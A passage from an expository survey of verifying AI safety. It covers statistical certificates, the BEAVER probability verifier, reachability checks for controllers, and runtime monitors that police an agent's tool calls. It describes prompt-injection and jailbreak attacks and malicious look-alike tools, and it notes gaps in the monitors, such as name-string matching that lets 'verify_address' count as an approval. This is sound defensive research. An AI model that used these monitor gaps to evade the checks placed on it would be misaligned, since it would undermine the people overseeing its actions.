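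An upper limit on an agent's success can show that the agent is unreliable, but not that it is safe. Approving an agent for use would require a lower limit on its success, and even that limit would apply only to the kinds of misleading tools in the specification.

### Errors by the oracle

A certificate bounds how often the oracle reports a failure, which may differ from how often the model fails. The fairness oracle matched human judgments of bias in only 76 percent of cases. Yeon and colleagues audited 200 decisions by their oracle, which combines fixed rules with a language model, and found that 93 percent matched human judgments. When they corrected the cases that the oracle had passed but people rejected, their main limits changed by at most 5 percentage points.

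Such errors can be larger than the uncertainty from sampling. Suppose an oracle detects three out of four real failures and 50 runs pass. The 7.1 percent limit applies to detected failures, so the real failure rate could be as high as 9.5 percent. If an oracle instead raises false alarms on 7 percent of good responses, even a perfect model appears to fail 7 percent of the time, and more samples cannot bring the limit below that.

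Chaudhary and colleagues treat better oracles as a separate research problem and let users replace the oracle without changing the rest of a Lumos program. This is sensible software design, but the certificate still depends on the oracle. An evaluator should have people check a random sample of the oracle's decisions and widen the certificate's limits to account for the errors they find.

### People who search for the worst prompt

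The guarantee also holds only for prompts drawn from the named distribution. Like the sampling estimates in earlier sections, it does not cover attackers who search for failures. If a prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the sample, the model can fail on it every time and the estimate will barely change.

An attacker who only draws prompts from the certified distribution can still succeed by trying many of them. If the failure probability is exactly 1 in 10,000, someone who tries 10,000 prompts has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one failure. A service that receives a million such prompts a day should expect about 100 daily failures.

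In their fairness paper, Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications describe average rather than worst-case behaviour. The Lumos paper defends this choice by arguing that some failures are inevitable among so many prompts, so Chaudhary and colleagues consider statistical certificates the strongest guarantee available for deployed models. They also include known attacks in the distributions, and argue that a short program is easy to update when new attacks appear. Each failed run records the exact prompt and response, which developers can use to fix the model.

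This is a good argument for measuring a failure rate, since every model would fail a yes-or-no test, but the rate is much weaker evidence of how a model would withstand real attackers. Sampling altered jailbreaks measures how well a model withstands random changes to those jailbreaks, while attackers will use other methods or learn from the model's responses. The tool-choice study comes closer to a real attack because its added tools are adapted to the agent's choices. When Yeon and colleagues removed this feedback but kept the same number of attempts, the limit for official-looking tools rose from 20 to 37 percent. They note that a stronger generator could push the limit below 20 percent.

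*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) aims for worst-case bounds on conversations instead. If the model stays safe in any single turn with probability at least p, a simple bound for k turns is p^k. With p = 0.99, this falls to 90 percent after 10 turns and 37 percent after 100. To get a tighter bound, the method groups similar points in a conversation into regions of the embedding space. It bounds the probability of staying safe within each region and when moving between regions, then finds the worst route through them. This bound holds even if that route is unlikely, so it covers a person who deliberately steers the conversation. But the method needs a worst-case certificate for single turns, which the statistical certificates above do not provide.

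## Can a proof cover every response a language model might give?

The certificates in the previous section rely on sampled responses. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues from the first section, instead adds up the model's probabilities. For a fixed prompt, this gives deterministic bounds on the probability that the response satisfies an oracle.

### Two bounds from an unfinished tree

Let μ(s) be the probability that the model answers the prompt with the response s. The quantity to bound is

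P = the sum of μ(s) over all complete responses s that satisfy the oracle.

A response is complete when it ends with the end marker or reaches a length limit. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10^165 sequences of 32 tokens, so nobody can examine every possible response.

BEAVER therefore builds only part of the tree of responses. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. Running the model once on the prompt and the tokens so far, which is called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of all the branches leaving that point. The tips of the unfinished tree form its frontier. Let S be the total probability of the tips that the oracle has accepted, V the total for those it has rejected, and U the total for the unresolved ones. These add up to 1, and the bounds are

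lower bound = S

upper bound = S + U = 1 − V

The lower bound assumes that everything unresolved will fail, and the upper bound assumes that it will all pass.

Suppose a chatbot must disclose that it is not human, and a user asks "Are you a robot?" A toy model starts its answer with "Yes" (probability 0.72), "No" (0.20) or "I" (0.08). After "Yes" it stops five times out of six, after "No" three times out of four, and otherwise it continues with a comma.

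| Step | Selected tip | Probability | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty response | 1.00 | run the model | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Yes", unfinished | 0.72 | run the model | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Yes", complete | 0.60 | oracle accepts | 0.60 | 1 |
| 4 | "No", unfinished | 0.20 | run the model | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5 | "No", complete | 0.15 | oracle rejects | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Answers that start with "Yes,", "No," or "I" have the remaining probability of 0.25. If the operator requires a probability of at least 0.90, the prompt has already failed, whatever those answers contain. Wadhwa and colleagues call such a prompt risky. A prompt is safe if its lower bound reaches the required level, and open if the required level falls between its lower and upper bounds.

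Some oracles can reject a response before it ends. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model writes shell commands and the oracle forbids a few dangerous ones. Checking only complete responses gives a lower bound of 0.58 and an upper bound of 0.91 after eight forward passes, so the prompt is still undecided at a threshold of 0.90. If the program rejects a response as soon as a forbidden command appears, the upper bound falls to 0.83 after five passes, which is below the threshold, so the prompt is classified as risky.

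### Expanding the most probable branch first

BEAVER always selects the most probable unresolved tip and stops when none has a probability above ε, a tolerance that the user chooses. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this kind reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes. A sequence is never more probable than its beginning, so every verifier must expand each unfinished sequence with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only these.

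The theorem doesn't guarantee that BEAVER classifies a prompt as quickly as possible. In the toy example, a verifier that expanded "No" before "Yes" would find the rejected answer after two forward passes instead of three, and V = 0.15 is enough to classify the prompt as risky. Such a verifier would have to guess where the violations are. In one test on insecure code, a rule that favoured branches near known violations classified 178 of 300 prompts, to BEAVER's 157, but used 30 percent more passes.

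The theorem also does not limit how much probability remains unresolved. If a model has 1,000 equally likely ways to phrase an answer, each has a probability of 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.001 can leave all of them unresolved.

### Why 70 billion parameters are manageable

BEAVER avoids the looseness of bound propagation by running the model on one exact token sequence at a time, so every layer produces single numbers instead of ranges. The only uncertainty is which token comes next, and the model computes the probability of each possible token.

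Larger models have slower forward passes but do not require more of them. In the toxicity test described below, BEAVER needed an average of 511 passes per prompt for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 560 for Qwen3 with 4 billion. At each length, fewer than 1/ε sequences can have a probability above ε. With a limit of 32 tokens and a tolerance ε of 0.001, BEAVER therefore needs at most 32,000 passes, regardless of model size.

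The price is that the proof covers a single prompt, so BEAVER has to start again if one word of it changes.

Response length is a harder limit than model size. If a model gives each token of a response a probability of 80 percent, the probability of the whole response falls below 0.001 after 31 tokens. A 500-token response stays above 0.001 only if its tokens average more than 98.6 percent. Varied phrasing also lowers the probability of each response. Wadhwa and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 301 cases the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, but BEAVER could certify only one of the answers as safe because a refusal can be worded in so many ways.

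### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three tasks:

- **Email addresses.** The prompt lists five people's names and addresses from a published archive of emails from the company Enron, then a sixth name. The oracle rejects any response that contains one of 3,294 addresses from the archive.
- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program that stops just before an insecure line. The oracle is a set of 64 pattern-matching rules.
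- **Toxic text.** The model continues the beginning of a sentence, and the oracle is a toxicity classifier called Detoxify.

Responses were limited to 16 tokens in the first task and 32 in the others. Each task had 300 prompts, all of which also contained adversarial instructions, such as an order never to refuse. The next table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order, at a required probability of 0.90.

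| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

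"Safe" is a weak guarantee here, since up to 10 percent of the responses to a safe prompt may break the rule. The address test may also count correct guesses as leaks, because many addresses can be worked out from a person's name and the pattern in the examples.

BEAVER needed an average of 19 forward passes per prompt for email addresses, 1,139 for code and 538 for toxic text. The code and toxic-text tasks took about two minutes per prompt. By processing 32 prompts at once, BEAVER finished all 300 in under 25 minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model.

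To save memory, the program drops very unlikely tokens and adds their probability to the upper bound, so the bounds still hold for the full model. An earlier tool, LLMCHECKER, gives a weaker guarantee because its results apply to a reduced model that can choose only from the full model's most probable tokens (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025, *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*).

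### How it compares with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a program that samples complete responses, applies the oracle to each new one and adds its exact probability to the same two bounds. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On email addresses, the verdicts were nearly the same, but the sampling program needed 13 times as many passes because it kept sampling the same few addresses.

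The factor of 7.6 overstates BEAVER's advantage over ordinary statistical testing, which does not need to add up exact probabilities. On toxic text, Gemma's average upper bound for a non-toxic response was 0.317, so on average at least 68 percent of its responses were toxic. If five of ten sampled responses are toxic, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate starts above 18 percent. Ten responses take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER used an average of 595 per Gemma prompt. Sampling has a 5 percent chance of error that BEAVER avoids, which matters when someone checks hundreds of prompts, but a tester who accepts that chance can often get an answer sooner.

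Sampling is clearly better for rare failures in varied text. Proving that fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses fail requires an unresolved probability below 0.0001. The table below shows how far BEAVER was from that level with the smallest Qwen3 model.

| Task | Tolerance | Average unresolved probability | Open prompts | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.01 | 0.393 | 176 | 219 |
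| Insecure code | 0.001 | 0.247 | 143 | 1,161 |
| Insecure code | 0.0001 | 0.153 | 99 | 6,126 |
| Toxic text | 0.01 | 0.268 | 118 | 82 |
| Toxic text | 0.001 | 0.224 | 103 | 561 |
| Toxic text | 0.0001 | 0.178 | 95 | 4,068 |

On code, each tenfold reduction in tolerance requires about five times as many passes and removes less than 40 percent of the unresolved probability. If that trend continued, reducing that probability even to 0.01 would take roughly 100 million passes per prompt. A statistical certificate for a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 37,000 clean samples, which would take at most 1.2 million passes.

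### What the bounds depend on

The bounds cover all responses to one prompt, up to the length limit, for one oracle and one set of weights. They also assume a temperature of 1, the setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. Many services use a lower temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

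This choice can change the verdict. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified greedy decoding on the code task, 163 of the smallest Qwen3 model's 300 verdicts changed. Most of these prompts went from open to safe, but the number of risky prompts also fell, from 103 to 85. A company that serves a model with fixed settings should verify it with those settings, which also takes less computation. At a temperature of 0.7, with choices restricted to the most likely tokens, only 9 code prompts stayed open, after an average of 305 passes.

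Rounding can also change the results. Two identical runs gave different verdicts on three to six of the 300 prompts because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. Strictly, each bound holds only for the probabilities computed in its own run.

### Bounds from one side

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the tree only for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a sound lower limit on the probability of harm, because missing some harmful responses can only make it too low. The limit therefore stays sound even when the search is guided by an imperfect guess about where harmful responses are. The program averages the model's internal activity separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, takes the difference between the averages as a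 direction, and expands probable branches where the activity points in that direction.

In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters how to make an explosive, and the oracle checked the responses for three chemical names. Sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful response and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2 percent for the probability of one. With the same budget, the search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. For a similar question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the proven lower bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A harmful answer is therefore possible, but the sampling interval for that question reached 26 percent, so the true risk remains almost entirely unknown.

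A one-sided method can never certify a prompt as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues found that the one they tested also certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did. On 50 toxicity prompts with the same budget, it certified 20 as risky for Gemma and 6 for the smallest Qwen3 model, while BEAVER certified 47 and 8. However, they used their own implementation of the method, and their 10 percent cut-off suits BEAVER better than a search designed for very rare harm.

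One-sided bounds work well when a few responses account for most of the probability of a violation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data almost word for word. A 50-token passage has more than 10^12 near-copies with at most two tokens replaced, but a model that has memorised the passage gives most of the probability to a handful of them. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, three near-copies had a total probability of 36 percent. The method keeps the most probable partial continuations at each step, typically 20. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, while a reliable estimate by sampling can require 100,000.

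*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful responses. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples responses from that version, and reweights them. A response that the unsafe version gives 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth of a response. This needs fewer samples than testing the original directly, but it provides an estimate rather than a deterministic guarantee.

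### From one prompt to many

BEAVER's verdicts can also be used to build a statistical certificate. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from several thousand combinations of a request and an adversarial context, so the share of risky prompts in the sample gives a confidence interval for the share in the whole distribution. In the email task, a prompt is risky if the model reveals a listed address with a probability above 10 percent. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts in this task are risky for every model. The paper's introduction gives the same figure for all three tasks, but its detailed results support only 27 percent for code and 14 percent for toxic text.

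These intervals give only a lower bound on the risk, because they count open prompts as not risky. For the smallest Qwen3 model on code, 103 of the 300 prompts were risky and 54 were safe. The same statistics show that at least 29 percent of the distribution is risky and at least 14 percent is safe, so the true risky share could be from 29 to 86 percent.

Chaudhary and colleagues instead used a Lumos program to call BEAVER on each prompt and average its bounds. They wrote ten specifications, each adding random jailbreak text to one request for an email address, and drew 50 prompts for each. Because the bounds are numbers between 0 and 1 instead of passes and failures, they used an empirical Bernstein interval, which accounts for their spread. For Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the average probability of keeping the address private was between 52 and 76 percent, so the model reveals it at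 least 24 percent of the time. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the range was 39 to 90 percent.

When they sampled one response per prompt instead, the interval was 94 to 99 percent for both models. They explain that the sampled responses reflect only the model's default decoding, while BEAVER covers all possible responses. The difference in decoding must explain the gap, since responses sampled from the distribution that BEAVER verified would leak at the rate it computes. The 24 percent figure therefore describes the model at a temperature of 1, and a service that uses the default settings may leak far less.

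The same combination works for a model that reasons before it answers, with random chains of reasoning in place of random prompts. In Wadhwa and colleagues' code task, the larger Qwen3 model drafted code that passed the oracle in 164 chains, but BEAVER certified the final answer as risky for 80 of those chains. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, which the answer then added, so the model had not necessarily changed its approach.

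### Inputs that a program can list

If a model has few possible inputs, a verifier can check all of them instead of a sample. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) verify a small transformer that plans how to manufacture a part. Its vocabulary has 53 tokens, and its input is one of 7,840 possible part descriptions. They turn the model's tree of outputs into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and pass it to a verifier called PRISM.

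The requirements are written in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for the probabilities of events over time. For example, `P=? [F ordered]` is a query for the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "ordered". That label marks complete plans that shape the part, then refine it, then finish its surface. As in BEAVER, the upper bound includes the probability of dropped branches.

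For the version trained on half of the data, they proved that the plan is in the right order with a probability of at least 0.90 for each of the 2,744 test parts. The version trained on 15 percent scored 100 percent on an ordinary accuracy test, which checks only the most likely plan, but on average 9.3 percent of its probability lay in branches too unlikely to follow. Some of this probability is hard to remove even in a well-trained model. For the version trained on 70 percent of the data, following tokens 50 times less likely reduced it only from 2.5 to 1.9 percent.

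Spieker and colleagues also applied the method to a molecule generator with 87 million parameters and about 2,700 tokens. Building the chain for one prompt took eight minutes on average. They make no claim about the model's inputs as a whole, because their 200 prompts were not a random sample of what users would enter.

Nobody can list every prompt a general chatbot might receive. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) seek to guarantee a narrower requirement, even for prompts an attacker chooses. Their method, VALID, bounds the probability that a model built for one purpose, such as customer support, responds with text from outside its domain.

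## Can the system around a model be verified when the model itself cannot?

Instead of proving something about a model, engineers can prove something about the machine or program that uses it. For a small learned controller, a verifier can still analyse the network, together with the physical system it steers. A language model is too large for that, so the proof has to treat its output as arbitrary text. If y1, y2, … are the model's outputs, the claim is

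for every sequence y1, y2, …, the actions that the program carries out obey the rule.

This is a worst-case claim, which sampling cannot support, and it holds for a model of any size. But the rule can cover only what the surrounding program controls.

### Controllers in a loop

A controller's output changes the state of a physical system, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. In Vehicle's proof about the car in a crosswind, people wrote the argument about this loop by hand. Reachability tools automate this kind of argument. They start from a set of possible states, bound the network's outputs over that set, and use the equations of motion to enclose every state the system could reach before the next control step. They repeat this from the new set. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

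Loose bounds are a bigger problem here than in a single run of a network, because each step's error feeds into the next. Suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true range halves at every step. A tool that bounds x and u separately computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u, and therefore −1.5 to 1.5 for x + u. After ten steps the true range is about ±0.001, but the computed range is about ±58.

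Good tools therefore track how the output depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to controllers, bounds the output by linear functions of the state and combines them with polynomial approximations of the physics. In the example, this reduces x − 0.5x to 0.5x, which removes the error.

### What the tools settled in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition among tools that verify such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, which contain 23 problems. The controllers have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. The largest physical systems, an aeroplane and a quadrotor, have 12 state variables.

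In one benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons updates the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The cars start at least 79 metres apart. The required gap grows with the following car's speed and starts at about 52 metres. All four tools proved that the cars stay far enough apart for five seconds, and each took at most 3.2 seconds to run.

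| Tool | Problems reported | Proved | Disproved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

One of immrax's two disproofs is uncertain because the report's text says the same problem was verified. One of CORA's proofs covers only a reduced version of the problem. Together, the tools settled 21 of the 23 problems as posed, with 14 proofs and 7 counterexamples.

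One of the two open problems is balancing a pole on a moving cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to follow 500 steps. CORA completed the proof after shrinking the range of starting values to 40 percent in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original set.

The other open problem is a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, in which the permitted speed falls as the craft gets closer. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of this limit. The margin is also thin, since one starting state has a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities.

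The size of the starting set also mattered a great deal for the quadrotor. CORA completed the proof in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach completed it only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions that vary.

Training made a robot controller easier to verify, as it did for image classifiers. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained on single points to steer around an obstacle, but only 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained on sets of states.

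### A monitor between the model and its tools

An agent acts through tool calls, so a program called a monitor can intercept each proposed call and decide whether to run it. The monitor gives protection even when the model has been misled, for example by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads.

A monitor can enforce any rule that is broken by a specific action, because it can block that action. It cannot force a model to take an action, such as closing an account the model has opened. This limit may matter little in practice, since all 15 of the practical agent policies in *Agentproof*'s (2026) evaluation only forbid actions. *Agentproof* can check some of these rules before deployment, without a monitor. If a developer has fixed an agent's workflow as a graph of steps, it checks whether any path through the graph bypasses a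 required approval.

### Conditions on a single call

The simplest rules look at one call at a time. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this example for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The monitor runs the check before any transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the user has to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. The other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action, or ask the model to reconsider.

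The language has an exact semantics, but the paper proves nothing about the checks, which are ordinary Python functions. An agent can also do anything that no rule covers. In a test with risky programming requests, hand-written rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. Of the 89 that passed, 58 were in two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw.

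Progent reverses that default and blocks every call that no rule allows. In the notation of Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a rule that lets an agent send chat messages only to Alice looks like this:

```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" },
  fallback return "Only messages to alice are allowed"
```

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This model could also be misled, so an SMT solver checks each change by looking for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones do not. If there is none, the change takes effect automatically; otherwise, someone has to approve it. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls cannot grow between approvals.

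On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. That result does not depend on the theorem, because the test setup approved every proposed expansion. Most of the protection came from the initial rules, which cut the share to 2.5 percent without any updates. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates needed such a review.

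The theorem also assumes that the initial rules were right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls manual policy writing error-prone and notes that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's text output. On a second benchmark, 3.9 percent of attacks still succeeded, most of them involving malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine tools. The statistical certificates for tool selection measured the same weakness.

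### The order of actions

A rule such as "no payment before approval" depends on what happened earlier. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as ONCE, which means "at some point in the past". In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the formula given to a monitoring program called MonPoly describes a violation, as a VNN-LIB query does. Reduced to payments, it reads

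```
financial(c) AND NOT (ONCE[0,1000000] approval(c))
```

where c identifies the case and the brackets give the time window. The formula is exact, but its link to the world is crude. A tool counts as financial if its name contains a string such as "payment" or "wire", and as an approval if its name contains a string such as "confirm" or "verify". A tool named `verify_address` would therefore count as permission to pay. This is another embedding gap, and no proof about the formula would reveal it.

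Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that can compare the details of the two actions. In its notation, the rule could be

```
Before(pay(order = a), True, approve(order = b), a == b)
```

The rule requires an approval for the same order before every payment. `True` means the rule has no exceptions. Rules can also refer to stored data, such as who owns an order. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and uses an SMT solver to check whether some continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, the model has to try again. With open-weight models, Agent-C does this while the model is still generating output, so it can discard the faulty call without processing the prompt again.

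Kamath and colleagues prove that if the history obeys the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the history with that call added obeys them too. The proof assumes that the tools report their data correctly and that no other program changes the data in the meantime. The rule above also has a loophole, because one approval covers any number of payments for the same order.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes the rules for an agent's calls in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a call if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and every check runs without error. Without the last condition, a missing fraud record could count as "not fraudulent". LeanGuard also ties each confirmation to one exact action and lets the agent use it only once.

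The proof in Lean covers every possible history and shows that the monitor allows a call only if the temporal rules do. Unlike the proofs about Vehicle's compiler, it applies to the code that runs. It still assumes that every important call goes through the monitor and that the surrounding software reports the state of the world accurately. The proof also doesn't cover turning a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model did this and sometimes made mistakes.

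Other systems use different notations for similar rules. *Sapien* (2026) describes the permitted sequences of calls with regular expressions that can also compare data. *VIGIL* (2026) turns every decision into a single SMT query.

### Where the text came from

Neither kind of rule takes account of where an argument came from. An email address typed by the user and one planted by an attacker are both just text. Information-flow rules attach a label to each piece of data and carry it along. Anything computed from untrusted data becomes untrusted too. A rule could then be

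pay(to = x) is allowed only if label(x) = trusted.

The strongest version of this requirement is itself a form of robustness. For a user request q and any two untrusted texts u and u′, it demands

protected actions(q, u) = protected actions(q, u′).

The perturbation set contains every text an attacker could write and is far larger than any set in the earlier sections. The specification doesn't need to define when two texts mean the same thing, because it forbids untrusted text from affecting the protected actions at all.

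Labels on arguments alone are not enough, because untrusted text could still cause the model to pay a trusted recipient. CaMeL (2025) therefore works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, so that text read later cannot change them. FIDES (2025) tracks labels for trustworthiness and confidentiality while the agent runs. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's architecture and makes the agent less useful, while FIDES needs someone to label the data sources in advance.

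The strict requirement inevitably makes an agent somewhat less useful. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, the email has to determine the actions. *Trident* (2026) includes a milder case, in which the user asks the agent to pick the cheapest offer that meets a deadline and pay the quoted price, which has to come from outside text. *Trident*'s monitor records which tool, record and field each such value came from, and its rules can refer to the trust labels on a call. A suitable rule can then let an outsider's text influence the amount but keep it from redirecting the payment.

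### What the rules cost

The next table compares agents with and without a monitor. The harm columns give the share of runs with a successful attack, a hazardous action or a forbidden call, depending on the test.

| System and test | Harm without | Harm with | Tasks done without | Tasks done with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79% by hazard | 0% | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Agent-C, retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
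| Agent-C, airline, GPT-5 | 2.0% | 0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| LeanGuard, customer service | 2.0% | 0% | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, read-only, direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Agent-C's score counts a task only if the agent completed it and followed the rules. On retail tasks, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 26 percent without Agent-C and 53 percent with it. Without Agent-C, the model followed the rules in only 38 percent of runs, so its score could not have exceeded 38 percent. With Agent-C, it completed more tasks within the rules, but the figures do not show whether it completed more tasks overall. It also took 44 percent longer per task.

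LeanGuard's customer-service result comes from five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. The small drop could be chance, though it combines a 7.9-point fall in retail with slight gains elsewhere. When the monitor gave no reason for blocking a call, success fell to 68.9 percent, because agents often just repeated the call.

In the last row, the operator granted too little authority: agents could read a customer's records but could not change anything. In telecom, where tasks rarely need changes, task success stayed at 75 percent while successful direct attacks fell from 55 to 2 percent. In travel, finance and legal work, task success fell to zero. The low attack rates in those three areas are not very impressive, since a monitor that blocks every change also blocks harmful ones.

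Still, 289 direct and indirect attacks succeeded. LeanGuard did not allow a tool call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A monitor for tool calls cannot prevent that, even if it is proven correct.

### Certificates for the steps after the model

Some pipelines process a model's text before anyone relies on it. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) proposes that each structured step after the model produce a proof for Lean to check. The model stays on the untrusted side of a boundary, and everything on the trusted side is an exact computation. A certificate is valid if Lean accepts the proof and an automatic audit finds no assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms and a published list.

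Suppose a system recommends a drug and splits its reasoning into separate claims. It reports 95 percent support, although the drug's official label contradicts one claim, about the patient's kidney function. Koomullil's certificate also counts contradictions, and it proves that their total weight stays below a limit. But a model still decides how to split the answer into claims and whether a source contradicts each one. These judgments appear on the published list as two of five "oracles" that no proof covers. (Koomullil uses the word for any unproved judgment by a model or a person.)

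In a test on questions about documents, the certificate caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of answers. A method based on embedding similarity had to block at least 26.6 percent to catch them all.

Another test used certificates for an agent's file operations. Each action needs a proof that certain conditions hold before and after it, and the proofs that chain these steps together depend on no axioms. The certificates blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions, short of the 95 percent target Koomullil had set in advance. A simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 percent. The proofs were correct, but the conditions did not cover some kinds of unsafe action. The log showed which conditions were missing.

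The certificates establish that a calculation follows from its inputs. Koomullil does not claim that they show a diagnosis is right, because proving that would require a formal description of the world.

### Can the world be part of the proof?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety-critical AI should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The ARCH-COMP problems already have all three parts, on a small scale.

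The main objection is that nobody can model the physical world well enough. Even in small problems, the result can depend on what the model of the world assumes. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range if it acts every 0.05 seconds, but the same controller fails if it acts continuously, as immrax's method assumes. In an aircraft benchmark with a descent of 22.5 feet per second, three tools proved that the planes stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. They come too close if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings them closer. For a general-purpose assistant, the model of the world would need equations for how people react to what they read, which nobody has.

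One reply is that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is cautious. The proof about the car in a crosswind allows any wind whose speed changes by no more than a set amount per step, so it doesn't need a wind forecast. A cautious model can also allow every choice a pilot might make. This works when someone can find limits that real conditions stay within. But wider limits are harder to verify, as in the quadrotor example, and they can make the property false.

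Another option is to check the model while the system runs and switch to a simple, safe controller when observations no longer match the model. This protects against errors detected in time, provided a safe fallback exists. A car can often stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and an agent cannot take back a message it has already sent.

Supporters also point out that engineers certify bridges and aircraft with imperfect mathematical models, safety margins and tests. The comparison is fair when engineers understand the physics of the machine, but weaker when a system faces attackers, who will look for whatever such a model leaves out. Supporters also expect AI to help write larger mathematical models and proofs, but more automated proof would not settle whether the models are accurate, which still takes measurement.

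The approach therefore looks most promising where the relevant part of the world is small or already digital. A shop's database records who owns an order and whether the customer has paid, so LeanGuard needs little more than an accurate copy of that database. No comparable database records how an agent's advice affects a patient.

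## Can the specification stay in plain English?

Whether a specification uses words or symbols is a separate question from whether its meaning is fixed, so that each case has exactly one answer. People often confuse the two when they argue about whether a specification can stay in plain English.

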